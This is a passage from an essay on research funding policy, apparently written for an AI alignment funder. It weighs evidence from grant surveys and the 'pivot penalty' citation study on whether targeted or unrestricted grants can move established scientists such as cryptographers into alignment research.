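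That result is evidence against the hope that plentiful money makes scientists bold, but these were first-time grant holders who still had to satisfy project reviewers. It applies more to easy competition for ordinary grants than to unrestricted funding, and still less to researchers thirty years into their careers.

Neither the studies of the doubling nor the study of prizes followed individual newcomers to see how many stayed in a subject after the funding ended. The increase in continuing scientists after prizes suggests that scientists can stay with a topic when interest in it lasts. Emergencies can also move people quickly, as when institutions redeployed malaria researchers to COVID-19, but a move under instruction is poor evidence that researchers' interests have changed for good. Retention is therefore an open question, which an alignment funder could help to answer by recording what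 its grantees publish for at least five years after their last payment.

### Old work in the funder's words

Researchers can also respond to a call by describing their existing work in the funder's terms. This relabelling lets them collect the money without moving into a new field. A cryptographer with a half-finished proof about secure computation might add two paragraphs on oversight of AI systems and send the same project to an alignment funder. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because the proof may be useful for alignment in a way that nobody in the field had noticed until the call prompted the cryptographer to think about it.

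Text similarity is poor at detecting when scientists change their wording but not their research. A scientist who borrowed rare terms from a funding call would appear to have moved towards it, even if the experiments stayed the same. If this was common in the NIH data, changing the research itself cost more than Myers estimated, because some of the apparent movement was only a change of wording.

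Myers offers a little indirect evidence on whether the response to targeted money was cosmetic. The distance from a scientist's earlier papers to the call was related to the distance from those papers to the application, but not one for one. The two distances would have matched if every applicant had moved exactly as far as the call required, so scientists had some latitude in how they interpreted a call. But winners' later papers also shifted towards the subject of the call. Relabelling a series of papers that journal reviewers will read takes more effort than relabelling a proposal, so the response was probably not entirely cosmetic.

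Researchers can also drift away from the funded topic after winning a grant. Coburn, in *Why researchers change direction*, interviewed 21 biomedical scientists and found that research often changed direction between grant and publication. Almost all of them stressed chance discoveries, and many who had changed course credited some protected space in their funding. Coburn also cites recent studies in which research in one area led to advances in another more than half of the time. Twenty-one interviews cannot establish how often targeted money ends up supporting other topics, and none of this shows that scientists misled their funders. The evidence does support Coburn's conclusion that funders who want to set a direction will probably have to do more than attach money to a topic. She suggests tolerance of failure, support for collaboration and longer-term security, which are close to what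 people-based awards try to provide.

There is therefore little evidence on how common relabelling is. A funder worried about it could ask specialists to compare a grantee's methods and results before and after the award, ignoring titles and introductions. It could also ask applicants what they would work on without the grant, though they would have a reason to exaggerate the difference.

### Buying a destination

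Targeted money gives a funder some control over which subjects researchers move into. If the fourfold price holds for a particular move and the funder pays all of it through larger awards, directing one researcher costs as much as giving four people ordinary unrestricted grants. The unrestricted grants would bring more people into the subject only if more than one recipient in four chose it unprompted. Among Fields medallists, only a quarter of later papers fell outside the comfort zone, and those were spread over many subjects. On these figures a targeted call is better value, unless the recipients already lean strongly towards the funder's subject or the move is so long that it costs far more than four times as much as an ordinary grant.

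A call also gives newcomers different reviewers. The NIH convenes a separate panel for each call, so applicants don't have to persuade specialists in their old field that leaving it is a good idea. Because the call is public, researchers who were already curious can learn that the funder has money for their idea. An unrestricted award offers neither benefit, so its recipients have to find new problems, and people who can judge their first attempts, on their own.

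The funder overpays many applicants, because terms generous enough to attract someone whose work is far from the topic are also available to people working close to it, who would have come for much less. Since people apply mainly to calls close to their own work, the choice of problems may matter more than the amount of money. A call for theorems, for example, is much closer to a complexity theorist's work than a call for experiments on language models. It will attract more theorists for less money, but it also makes it easier for them to qualify by relabelling their existing work.

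## What researchers say they would do with free money

Randomly giving some professors unrestricted grants and others ordinary ones would show directly how the freedom changes their research, but it would be extremely expensive. Myers and Tham thought even an experiment on the size and length of grants would cost too much, so they asked professors what they would do with a hypothetical grant. The founders of Fast Grants, an emergency fund for COVID-19 research, asked scientists what they would do if they could spend their existing funding without restrictions. Only a third of the professors put less familiar work among their top two priorities, while most of the Fast Grants scientists said they would work outside their usual field.

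### An imaginary grant for any project

Between October 2022 and March 2023, Myers and Tham emailed a survey to 131,672 people listed as professors at about 150 American research universities. About 3.3% completed it. Myers and Tham kept the 4,175 respondents who were professors and did some research. These respondents worked in every broad field from history to medicine, and 59% had tenure.

Myers and Tham asked each professor to imagine suddenly receiving a grant that could be spent on any research project. They randomly varied the amount between $100,000 and $2 million, and the length between two and ten years. The professors then chose from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

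| Change | Professors choosing it | Effect of raising the grant from $100,000 to $2 million | Effect of extending it from two years to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% | +8 points | +3 points |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +5 points | +2 points |
| Increase speed | 36% | −7 points | −9 points |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | −5 points | +1 point |
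| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | −1 point | +3 points |

The last two columns apply Myers and Tham's estimates to the full range of grants they offered. Picking two of the five changes at random would select each one 40% of the time, so professors chose less related work less often than chance and riskier work more often. The two-thirds who didn't choose less related work may still be willing to try something new, because many may have ranked it third. At least 20% of the professors chose riskier projects but not less related ones, so willingness to take risks is distinct from willingness to move. These professors presumably had bolder versions of their current work in mind.

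Larger grants moved professors further towards what they were already doing. Myers and Tham tested ten effects, which makes it likely that one or two will look real by chance. After they corrected for this, the increase in the size of ongoing projects was still clear, but the fall in less related work was not (p = 0.12). The evidence that larger grants discourage exploration is therefore suggestive at best, and there is no sign that they encourage it.

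Myers and Tham suggest that starting a new line of work may require something scarce, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills. A professor can spend a little money looking into a new direction, but can't easily spend $2 million on it without that person. Their spending data fit this explanation, since professors with larger imaginary grants put a smaller share towards student and staff salaries and a larger share towards their own salary and training. Theorists may depend less on staff. Larger grants discouraged new directions less among professors who write books, many of whom probably also work without a laboratory. However, Myers and Tham grouped mathematicians with engineers and do not report on theorists separately.

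### Longer grants and tenure

Longer grants had no clear effect on risk-taking on average, but the effect differed greatly between professors with and without tenure. In one version of the estimates, extending the grant from two years to ten raised the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points and lowered the share of other professors by about 8. Myers told Nature (2024) that a professor whose contract comes up for renewal every year or two has to perform in that time, however long the grant lasts.

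Grant terms that made tenured professors bolder did not make them noticeably more willing to move to less related work. The predicted share choosing such work stayed between 32% and 37% across every combination of grant size and length that Myers and Tham offered, below the 40% expected if they had picked at random.

Realistic changes in grant design had much smaller effects than these extremes. The NIH introduced the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award in 2015, partly to let biomedical scientists take up new directions as opportunities arose. It offers about 30% more time and roughly 15% less money than the agency's usual grants. Myers and Tham estimate that switching to such a grant would change the share of professors choosing any of the five options by no more than about one percentage point. Changes of 15–30% in grant size or length moved the answers by only one or two points.

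Myers and Tham also asked professors how much grant money they would give up for more time. They described a grant lasting two to five years and asked how large a grant lasting six to ten years would have to be to be equally attractive. On average, the shorter grant offered $782,000 over three and a half years, and professors wanted $607,000 over eight years to match it. They would give up less than a quarter of the total for more than twice the time, which would leave them with much less money per year.

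Myers and Tham summarised these preferences by modelling the value of a grant as its amount raised to the power 0.77, multiplied by its length in years raised to the power 0.23. Doubling a grant's length is then worth about as much as adding 23% to the money. The most likely reason professors put so little weight on length is that they expect to win another grant when the current one ends. A cryptographer who has just moved into alignment can be less sure of that and may value time more. There is some support for this in the survey, where the third of professors who raised the least per hour of fundraising would give up about $72,000 for an extra year, compared with $47,000 for the third who raised the most.

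Professors valued research money far less than their own pay, however long the grant lasted. Myers and Tham asked them how low a salary they would accept in return for a larger research budget. The answers implied that a 1% rise in salary was worth about as much to them as a 13–14% rise in guaranteed research funding. A grant that can't increase a researcher's salary may therefore have little appeal to someone who could take a well-paid job at an AI company.

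### What the experiment could not vary

Every grant in Myers and Tham's experiment was unrestricted. They varied the size and length of the grants but did not compare unrestricted grants with restricted ones. The small effects they found show that professors with unrestricted money would make similar choices if they had a bit more or less of it, or a bit more or less time to spend it. The results don't show whether removing restrictions would change those choices, or by how much.

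The 33% figure does not measure the effect of freedom either. Some of those professors might have chosen less related work even with a project grant, and others may already have been planning it. Measuring the effect would require a second group of professors who imagined receiving the same money for work they had to describe in advance.

Myers and Tham's grants also came on top of the professors' other funding. On average, the professors were sure of about $431,000 in research funding over the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000. A free grant of $500,000 would make up about a third of the new total. The professor would still have to meet the usual conditions on the rest and do the work promised to other funders. Carl Bergstrom, co-author of the models of peer review and risk discussed earlier, gave Nature a similar explanation for the small effects. Bergstrom said that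 reasonable changes to a single grant may not "do enough to change the overall incentive structure" that scientists face.

### The Fast Grants survey

The economist Tyler Cowen, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, launched Fast Grants in April 2020. The fund made more than 260 grants totalling over $50 million, and decided on the earliest applications within 48 hours. In 2021 the founders surveyed the recipients and published the results in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, on the website of the venture capital firm a16z. Of those who replied, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding "in an unconstrained fashion".

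Of the recipients, 81% said they would make their research more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their standard field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely. *COVID 'Fast Grants' sped up pandemic science* (2021), a news story, reports that 81 people answered, so the 62% represents about 50 scientists. With so few respondents, chance alone could easily have moved that figure by ten points either way.

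Accounts of the survey question differ. The founders' article describes existing money without constraints, whereas the news story describes "unconstrained, permanent funding". In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, published as *We Know Shockingly Little About What Makes Humanity Prosper* (Klein 2022), Collison said the survey asked scientists how much they would change their research agenda if they could spend their grant money however they wanted. He stressed that the question did not offer them more money. They could answer not much or not at all, a little, or a lot. If the question did specify permanent funding, the 78% reflects security as well as freedom, and on Manso's account security could matter more.

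Collison had expected about a third of the scientists to want to do something meaningfully different. The actual share was more than twice that, but the recipients were an unusual group. To be eligible, they had to run their own laboratory or research programme and already be working on COVID-19. According to Klein's interview, most of them did not normally work on viruses. Many had therefore changed subject within weeks of the pandemic's start, and were probably more willing than most scientists to do so again. The survey also came from people who had just funded them and who openly considered ordinary funders too slow and conservative.

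### How both results can hold

The two surveys asked about different changes, and let people answer in different ways.

| | Myers and Tham | Fast Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined change | One additional free grant | Existing funding becomes free to use |
| People answering | 4,175 professors in all fields | 81 recipients of COVID-19 grants |
| Form of answer | The two most important changes out of five | Several changes allowed |
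| Would take more risk or be more ambitious | 53% | 81% |
| Would move away from current work | 33% | 62% |

The surveys' different answer formats could explain much of the gap. The three Fast Grants percentages add up to 187%, so many of the scientists must have chosen more than one change. In Myers and Tham's survey, a professor who wanted to expand a current project, take more risks and try another field had to leave one of these out. Someone who would count towards the 62% in the Fast Grants survey could therefore be missing from Myers and Tham's 33%.

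The scientists in the Fast Grants survey also seem to have been much more constrained by their funders than the professors in Myers and Tham's study. According to a16z's article, 57% of the scientists reported spending more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, while the professors spent an average of 9% of their time on fundraising. A biologist who pays six salaries from project grants would gain far more from the freedom that the Fast Grants question offered than a historian who needs little funding. The historian already has most of that freedom and would have little reason to answer "a lot".

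An alignment funder whose grant would be one of several a professor holds is making the kind of offer Myers and Tham described, and should expect the smaller response. It is less clear how theorists would respond. An award of $150,000 a year might cover nearly all of a cryptographer's research costs, which would make the offer more like the one in the Fast Grants survey. But the cryptographer could already have worked on a new problem without any grant, so funding restrictions would have been less of an obstacle to begin with.

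Interviews with recipients of small Danish grants suggest that scientists can value freedom even when the sum is modest. The VE scheme, according to Science|Business' *How letting researchers have fun pays*, awards about €266,000 over two years for early-stage, risky ideas and judges them without considering applicants' CVs. Recipients repeatedly contrasted the grants' freedom with mainstream funding, which pays more but imposes more bureaucracy and conditions. But they had all won by proposing something unusual, so their enthusiasm does not show that the freedom gave them their ideas.

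### Choosing risk for other people

Some experiments avoid part of the vagueness of a phrase like "more ambitious" by asking people to choose between described projects and inferring their attitudes to risk from their choices. In *The Risk of Caution*, Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2022) asked participants to decide which hypothetical research projects to fund, and offered financial rewards that favoured the riskier ones. Most participants still chose lower-risk projects over those more likely to bring a large payoff. People with a higher personal tolerance for risk were more likely to fund potential breakthroughs.

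The participants were master's students on a combined business and technology programme, so the result may not apply to senior scientists. It still shows that rewarding boldness may not be enough to overcome a preference for caution. An unrestricted grant offers no such reward, so recipients would have to prefer the bolder option themselves.

Scientists looked less cautious in *Choose Your Moments*, the experiment in which biomedical researchers preferred projects that divided reviewers. Its estimates imply that following expert scientists' preferences would change NIH funding decisions for about 10% of projects, worth billions of dollars a year. But these researchers were choosing what other people should work on. Someone can want the NIH to support a risky project in a distant field without wanting to spend five years on it, because the people who do the work suffer most if it fails.

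### What people say and what they do

Survey respondents have nothing at stake when they say how they would use hypothetical money. Myers and Tham tried to check whether theirs were careful and truthful by comparing the salaries they reported with public records, where these existed. The two figures were within 30% of each other for about three-quarters of the respondents compared. This suggests they answered honestly, but knowing one's salary is much easier than predicting what one would do with a $1 million grant. Myers and Tham acknowledge that their results depend on stated preferences being informative about behaviour, and Myers wants funders to test the results by varying real grants.

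Such predictions can mislead. In the Fast Grants survey reported in a16z's article, 64% of recipients also said that their COVID-19 work would not have happened without the grant. The founders add that most of these scientists might eventually have found the money elsewhere. Most of the Pioneer Award's unsuccessful applicants pursued at least part of their projects anyway, which supports the founders' view. Scientists may similarly overestimate how much their funders' rules keep them from doing what they want.

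The penalty they fear does seem to exist. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, a study of more than 100,000 renewals of NIH project grants between 1980 and 2015, counts moving away from one's earlier work as one of four kinds of risk. According to the abstract, quoted in a 2025 Marginal Revolution post of the same title, risky grants were renewed at markedly lower rates on all four measures, after adjusting for the characteristics of the investigator, grant and institution. Some of the moves may have produced weaker science, which would justify the reviewers' caution, but the lower chance of renewal is a deterrent either way. The study also shows that many scientists with restricted money moved anyway.

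Researchers' behaviour when the penalty largely disappears is a better guide to the effect of freedom than either survey. Even Fields medallists kept about three-quarters of their later papers inside their comfort zones. That is compatible with the Fast Grants answers if "outside their standard field" means a side project. If 62% of scientists each did a quarter of their work in another field, only about 16% of all their work would be there. Even if most scientists say they would leave their field if they could, an alignment funder should therefore expect many short projects and few permanent moves.

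Scientists' plans for free money also depend on how secure their current work is. Almeida (2026), in *Survey*, summarises a poll of nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers that the health news outlet STAT published in March 2026. More than a quarter had laid off laboratory staff, and over 40% had cancelled planned research projects. These researchers might well spend an unrestricted grant on rehiring staff and reviving cancelled projects, though some may be more willing to leave a field that can no longer support them. Myers and Tham's survey and the Fast Grants survey both came before these cuts, so neither shows which response would be more common.

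## How work fares when researchers change field

The further researchers move from their earlier work, the less likely their papers are to become highly cited. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, documents this pattern across millions of papers and calls it the pivot penalty. A funder who has paid several times the usual price to bring someone into a field has reason to worry about it. But the penalty shrinks by nearly half when Hill and colleagues compare each researcher's papers only with that researcher's other papers, and a newcomer's first papers in a field may not predict the later ones well.

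### Measuring distance by references

Hill and colleagues judge how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work by the journals it cites. They count how often each journal appears in the reference lists of the author's papers from the previous three years, and do the same for the new paper. They then calculate the cosine similarity between the two sets of counts, which is 1 if the journals appear in the same proportions and 0 if the two sets have no journal in common. Pivot size is one minus this similarity.

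Suppose there are only three journals, one each for cryptography, complexity theory and machine learning, and that over three years a cryptographer has cited them 80, 60 and 0 times respectively.

| New paper | Cryptography references | Complexity references | Machine learning references | Pivot size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Cryptography applied to machine learning | 12 | 0 | 16 | 0.52 |
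| Machine learning only | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 |

For the second paper, multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding the results gives 80 × 12, or 960. The next step is to divide this by the length of each set of counts, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The lengths are 100 for the old references and 20 for the new ones, so the similarity is 960/2,000, or 0.48, and the pivot size is 1 − 0.48, or 0.52.

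Three researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the range of pivot sizes. One had modelled urban crime and turned to forecasting the spread of the virus, a pivot of 0.95. Another had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza and moved to a vaccine for the new coronavirus, a pivot of 0.51. The third already worked on a related coronavirus in camels, so the pivot was only 0.18. Pivot size averages about 0.7 when researchers publish in one of 22 broad fields for the first time and about 0.5 for their other papers, so many moderate pivots happen within a field.

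The measure works less well for computer scientists, who publish much of their research in conference proceedings. Publication databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal, so a complexity theorist who publishes at the same conference every year can appear to have moved. Of the ten small fields in which Hill and colleagues found no penalty, the three largest are branches of computing. The larger computer science fields do show a penalty, but the measure may understate it because it counts some ordinary papers as moves.

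### The penalty between and within careers

Hill and colleagues applied the measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the most cited 5% from its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for papers with the largest. Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 93.5% of 153 fields, and the relationship has become steeper over time in most of them. American patents show a similar pattern.

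The citation data give little sign that large pivots bring a better chance of a breakthrough in return for a lower average. Exploration offers that trade in Manso's model, and a funder might accept it. Hill and colleagues tried several citation thresholds, from the top 10% of papers to the top 0.1%, and papers in the lowest tenth for pivot size were three to seven times as likely to pass each one as papers in the highest tenth. Papers with large pivots were novel, in that they tended to combine journals that other scientists rarely cite together, but they lacked the grounding in familiar combinations that highly cited papers usually also have.

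Data on published papers also omit work that was never published. Among 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published as articles within five years, compared with only two-thirds of those with the largest. If that two-thirds share held for all papers with the largest pivots, their 2.2% hit rate would fall to about 1.5% when unpublished papers are included.

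Much of the gap between 7.4% and 2.2% is a selection effect, because researchers who often make large pivots differ from those who rarely do. To control for these differences, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, using 3.7 million records from 2005 to 2010.

| Papers compared | Change in the chance of a hit as pivot size goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| By any researchers | −7.5 percentage points |
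| By the same researcher | −4.1 points |
| By the same researcher in the same journal | −3.1 points |

The last row also gives some evidence on whether journals or readers are biased against outsiders. When one author has two papers in the same journal, the one further from the author's earlier work tends to draw fewer citations, even though both carry the same name and passed the same editors. Some of the remaining gap could come from reputation, because readers may ignore an unfamiliar name on a topic they know well.

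The penalty for changing field does not clearly increase with seniority. In the raw data, it grows with each year of a career by about 1.6% of its starting size. Hill and colleagues call this small, but over thirty years it would increase the penalty by about half. When researchers are compared with themselves, the penalty is smaller for senior researchers. Among people who had each published five papers in the previous three years, the penalty for a full pivot was 3.1 points for those at least ten years into their careers and 5.0 points for those in their first three years. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to prefer young recruits on the ground that older ones cannot adapt.

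### Moves prompted by a retraction

Comparing researchers with themselves does not account for changes during a career. Someone may take up a new subject because they have run out of ideas in the old one, in which case their papers might have become weaker even if they had stayed. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for moves with an outside cause.

They started with 13,455 retracted papers and identified 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction but had not co-written it. A retraction makes related work look less reliable, which gives these researchers a reason to change direction. They compared these researchers with 162,793 others who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journals and years.

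After a retraction, the average pivot size of the affected researchers' papers rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. The effects were larger, at 0.037 and 0.7 percentage points, for the 18,505 people who had cited the retracted paper more than once and so had relied on it more. This pattern would be expected if larger pivots lower the hit rate.

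Dividing the fall in hits by the rise in pivot size gives a loss of 16 to 19 points for a full pivot, four to five times the figure from comparing each researcher's own papers. Moves under pressure may go worse than chosen ones because the researcher has had no time to prepare and no better idea to pursue. But a retraction can also do damage without any move, by ruining a half-finished project or driving away colleagues who would have cited it. The division wrongly attributes all of that damage to the size of the pivot.

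A smaller test in psychology suggests that such damage is real. In 2015, a replication project tested 100 psychology papers from 2008, and 64 failed to replicate. Hit rates then fell by 1.5 percentage points among the 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed papers, while their pivot size rose by only 0.014. The same division implies that a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The margin of error is very wide, but a fall that large after such a small change of direction probably had other causes too. The retraction evidence supports the claim that moving lowers impact, but doesn't give a reliable figure for how much.

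### COVID-19 and the pull of a new subject

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a reason to move into a new subject, because few subjects have ever had so much demand for new work. Scientists published some 95,500 papers on it in 2020. These papers had not had time to gather citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by the journals that accepted them, scoring each journal by the share of its past papers that had become hits.

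COVID-19 papers did better than other papers at the same distance from their authors' earlier work. But among COVID-19 papers, those far from their authors' earlier work did worse than those close to it. Interest in the subject therefore helped everyone who wrote about it, but specialists kept an advantage.

In more than four-fifths of fields, researchers who wrote COVID-19 papers were older on average than their colleagues and had stronger citation records. They also worked in teams about 28% larger than was usual in their fields, often with new coauthors. Larger teams and new coauthors were both associated with better results, but the penalty remained after Hill and colleagues adjusted for them and for age, past impact and funding. It also remained when they compared each person's COVID-19 papers with their other papers from 2020.

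For alignment, this suggests that rising interest in AI could give a newcomer's work a wider audience than the same person would find working on an unfashionable problem. It is also a reason for recruits to choose problems close to what they already know. A cryptographer who proves a theorem about supervising an untrusted system is staying close to their own field, more like the virologist who had studied camels than the crime modeller.

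### Grants and distant work

Hill and colleagues also checked which papers from 2020 acknowledged a grant, using a database that covers about 600 funders. The share fell steadily as pivot size rose, and COVID-19 papers were less likely than others to acknowledge funding at every pivot size. This is presumably in part because a researcher who has just left the subject of a project grant has no grant to acknowledge, and may not yet have the record to win one in the new field.

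Funding did not remove the penalty for large pivots, which did worse than small ones both with and without a grant. A sceptic of unrestricted funding could take this as evidence that money does not help researchers succeed once they change field. An advocate could argue that ordinary grants keep researchers in their existing fields.

We can't infer much about unrestricted funding from either reading, because Hill and colleagues did not examine it separately. A paper supported by a Simons award or an HHMI appointment would be grouped with those supported by standard NIH project grants, which are far more common. A tenured theorist who needed no grant would count as unfunded despite being free to work on anything.

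Unrestricted funding might reduce the penalty for changing field by letting researchers learn a new field before they had to publish in it, or increase it by letting them follow interests they had little preparation for. Comparing award winners with narrowly unsuccessful finalists who moved equally far from their earlier work would help to distinguish these possibilities. The comparison would need to count papers as well as citations, since output can fall after a move, as it did among Fields medallists.

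### Citations, first papers and young fields

Citations measure attention from other researchers, which may not be what a funder wants. A proof that changed how a few AI developers supervise their models could be extremely valuable and draw only twenty citations. Hill and colleagues also measured use in other ways. Inventors were less likely to cite high-pivot papers in their patents, and when listed companies received patents, their share prices implied lower values for the high-pivot ones. Investors have no obvious reason to protect academic disciplines from outsiders, so the penalty probably doesn't come only from specialists' prejudice. But companies often assign inventors to new subjects, and researchers who choose their new subject might do better.

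Evidence from doctoral admissions suggests that the penalty has causes besides science's incentive structure, which an opinion piece in the magazine Undark (2025) blames for it. Funders may therefore be unable to fix it just by rewarding people differently. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who wanted to change discipline already faced a penalty, before they had any reputation or network to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who had published in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of it, so some of the admissions committees' doubt seems to be about whether anyone in the field will vouch for the newcomer. However, those who were admitted to a new discipline were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to have exceptional success, so part of the doubt was justified. Established researchers may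 not have the same trouble, because they have already proved they can finish a project.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published an evaluation of an earlier version of the pivot study. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025), the anonymous evaluator praises the data and the breadth of the method but says that the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, that the rewards might take longer to arrive, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that fields might be a better basis than journals for measuring distance.

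Hill and colleagues address most of these objections in the published version. They found a similar penalty whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition is unlikely to explain it, at least within a decade. The penalty also persisted when they repeated the analysis with 154 fields in place of some 40,000 journals. The comparison of one author's papers in the same journal addresses part of the concern about journals' preferences. The analysis remains weakest on the benefits of pivoting. A researcher may bring back a method that improves later work in the old field, or give specialists in the new one an idea that they develop and get the credit for, and a citation count for the paper itself would miss both.

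Another problem is that the pivot score falls as a researcher keeps publishing in the new field. The invented cryptographer's first machine learning paper had a pivot size of 1. Its 30 references then become part of the author's record, so a second paper like it would score only 0.71, and a fifth would score 0.23 even if all the old cryptography papers still counted. Once those papers were more than three years old, the score would fall to zero. If the cryptographer's sixth paper transformed the field, it would count as a success for staying in the same field. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty also appears when they compare each paper with everything its author had written before, but that comparison still includes the papers written since the move. The penalty is therefore best understood as a disadvantage for new arrivals, and it provides little evidence about how people do after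 ten years.

Hill and colleagues average the pivot sizes of a paper's authors in many of their analyses, which can also hide a researcher's move into a new field. If the cryptographer wrote that first paper with four alignment researchers who each scored 0.1, the average would be 0.28, and the cryptographer's successful move into alignment would look like a small pivot by all five authors.

Alignment is also much younger than most of the fields in the data. A newcomer to an old field must learn decades of results, but specialists in a young field have less of a head start and may lack methods that outsiders have. Research on COVID-19 is the nearest thing to a test of this argument, and it partly supports it. Among COVID-19 papers, larger pivots were associated with worse journals in about 60% of fields, compared with about 90% for other papers published that year. Some of the fields had as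 few as 20 COVID-19 papers, so many of the exceptions could be noise. The subject also became crowded quickly, with 95,500 papers in its first year.

An alignment funder also needs a different comparison from the study's. A cryptographer who stays in cryptography produces no alignment research, so the funder should compare the newcomer with whoever else in alignment could use the money. Suppose that one in ten of a distinguished cryptographer's papers is a hit. If a full pivot lowered that rate by four percentage points, as it does for the average researcher, it would fall to 6%, still above the average, which is 5% in every field by definition. Strong researchers may lose more than four points because they start from a higher rate. Even so, a move can greatly lower a researcher's own hit rate and still be good for the new field.

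### Whether AI makes a new field cheaper to enter

Part of the penalty presumably comes from not knowing the new field's literature, methods and standards, and AI tools might help with each. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) predicts that AI agents will make it easier to do research outside one's own specialty. A machine learning researcher interested in protein folding could have an agent teach them the biology, find the key papers and write code for the measures that biologists use. In the earlier example based on Manso's model, halving the retraining would lower the break-even point from eleven periods to about seven.

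*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, Nature, January 2026), the best-known study of AI and the breadth of research, seems at first to suggest the opposite. It analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but papers that used AI covered a range of topics 4.63% narrower than other papers did. To measure the range, the researchers used a language model to map the papers as points in an abstract space, with similar subjects close together, and calculated how much of the space a random batch of papers spanned.

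This finding is weak evidence of how changing field affects researchers' work. The AI was mostly a research method, such as a neural network that classifies images, and only 0.75% of the papers used it. The study left out mathematics and computer science. Most importantly, it measured how widely papers were spread across subjects, not whether researchers moved between subjects. If ten chemists from ten specialties all took up the same data-rich problem, each would have pivoted, and chemistry would have become narrower. Hao and colleagues think something like this has happened, with AI drawing research towards subjects with plenty of data.

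There is some evidence that language models help people find unfamiliar literature. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing, people who reached scientific preprints through Bing began to open a more diverse set of them than people who came through Google. Researchers who adopted language models in their writing also began to cite books and less-cited work more often. However, finding a paper is much easier than learning to judge it.

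Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, well above the earlier trend. Average pivot size, by a measure much like that of Hill and colleagues, rose most among established scientists, from 0.223 to 0.256, and hardly changed among junior scientists. This is encouraging for anyone recruiting senior people, who have the least time to retrain and would gain most from a quicker way into a new field.

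It is much less clear that AI caused the change. Zheng and colleagues present their results as descriptive. Scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI-assisted writing were already more exploratory before 2022, although the gap widened afterwards. Some researchers may have been leaving COVID-19 work as the pandemic faded. Others may have entered a new field only by applying AI to their old problems, which can make a biology paper count as a computer science paper. Even for the established scientists, the rise of 0.033 is far smaller than the pivot of 0.51 for a vaccine researcher who moved from HIV and influenza to COVID-19.

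Science as a whole has changed less. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million papers in five disciplines and found that most trends from before 2023 continued. The variety of topics in mathematics and physics stayed flat. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since well before ChatGPT, as the discipline converged on deep learning. Neither this study's measure of variety nor the one Hao and colleagues used follows authors between fields, so these results do not contradict the evidence that more individuals are moving.

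How much AI helps a researcher who changes field probably depends on which of the new field's tasks they need to do. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) describe a theory in which AI opens some tasks, such as data analysis in the social sciences, to people without specialist training. It closes others, such as theoretical physics, by giving the most help to people who already have deep expertise. On this account, a complexity theorist who wants to run experiments on language models should find the move much easier because AI can write and debug the code, while an experimentalist who wants to prove theorems would gain less. In Bianchini and Coroama's data, from about 117,000 papers, members of research teams took on a narrower range of tasks after ChatGPT appeared, so easier access to other people's skills has not yet turned most scientists into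 generalists.

These data all end in 2025, and the tools have improved much since. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) reports that mathematics preprints departed only slightly from their earlier trend through 2025, and that a surge became clear only in 2026. It attributes the delay partly to a threshold of reliability that models and the available checks had to reach before they could be used routinely. If so, theorists may only now be seeing the fall in costs that researchers looked for in the earlier studies.

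Making research easier to produce also creates a bottleneck in checking it. With AI tools, many newcomers can write plausible alignment papers without knowing whether the problem matters or the assumptions make sense. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) argues that experienced researchers could make especially effective use of AI, because someone has to choose among the growing number of possible directions and interpret the results. Senior recruits bring some of that judgement, but much of it concerns their old field. The few people in alignment who can judge a newcomer's first result would have more papers to read.

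## Programmes that set out to move established scientists into another field

A funder can make a newcomer's first results easier to judge by paying someone in the new field to work alongside them. Programmes to move established scientists have often paid for a host, time to learn or a circle of colleagues, as well as for research. The Rockefeller Foundation, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), the Simons Foundation and Schmidt Sciences have each run a well-known one. All four mostly funded people rather than projects, but they usually had a view about which fields those people should enter. None chose recipients at random, so their records can't show how many recipients would have moved anyway.

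### Max Delbrück's second choice

In 1932 Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of natural science at the Rockefeller Foundation and began to concentrate its money on biology that used the methods of physics and chemistry. The foundation chose the field, and its officers looked for people to work in it. It funded fellowships, laboratory work and expensive instruments. Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology known for his work on the structure of crystals, began studying haemoglobin in the mid-1930s with the foundation's money and encouragement. He continued to work on proteins for decades.

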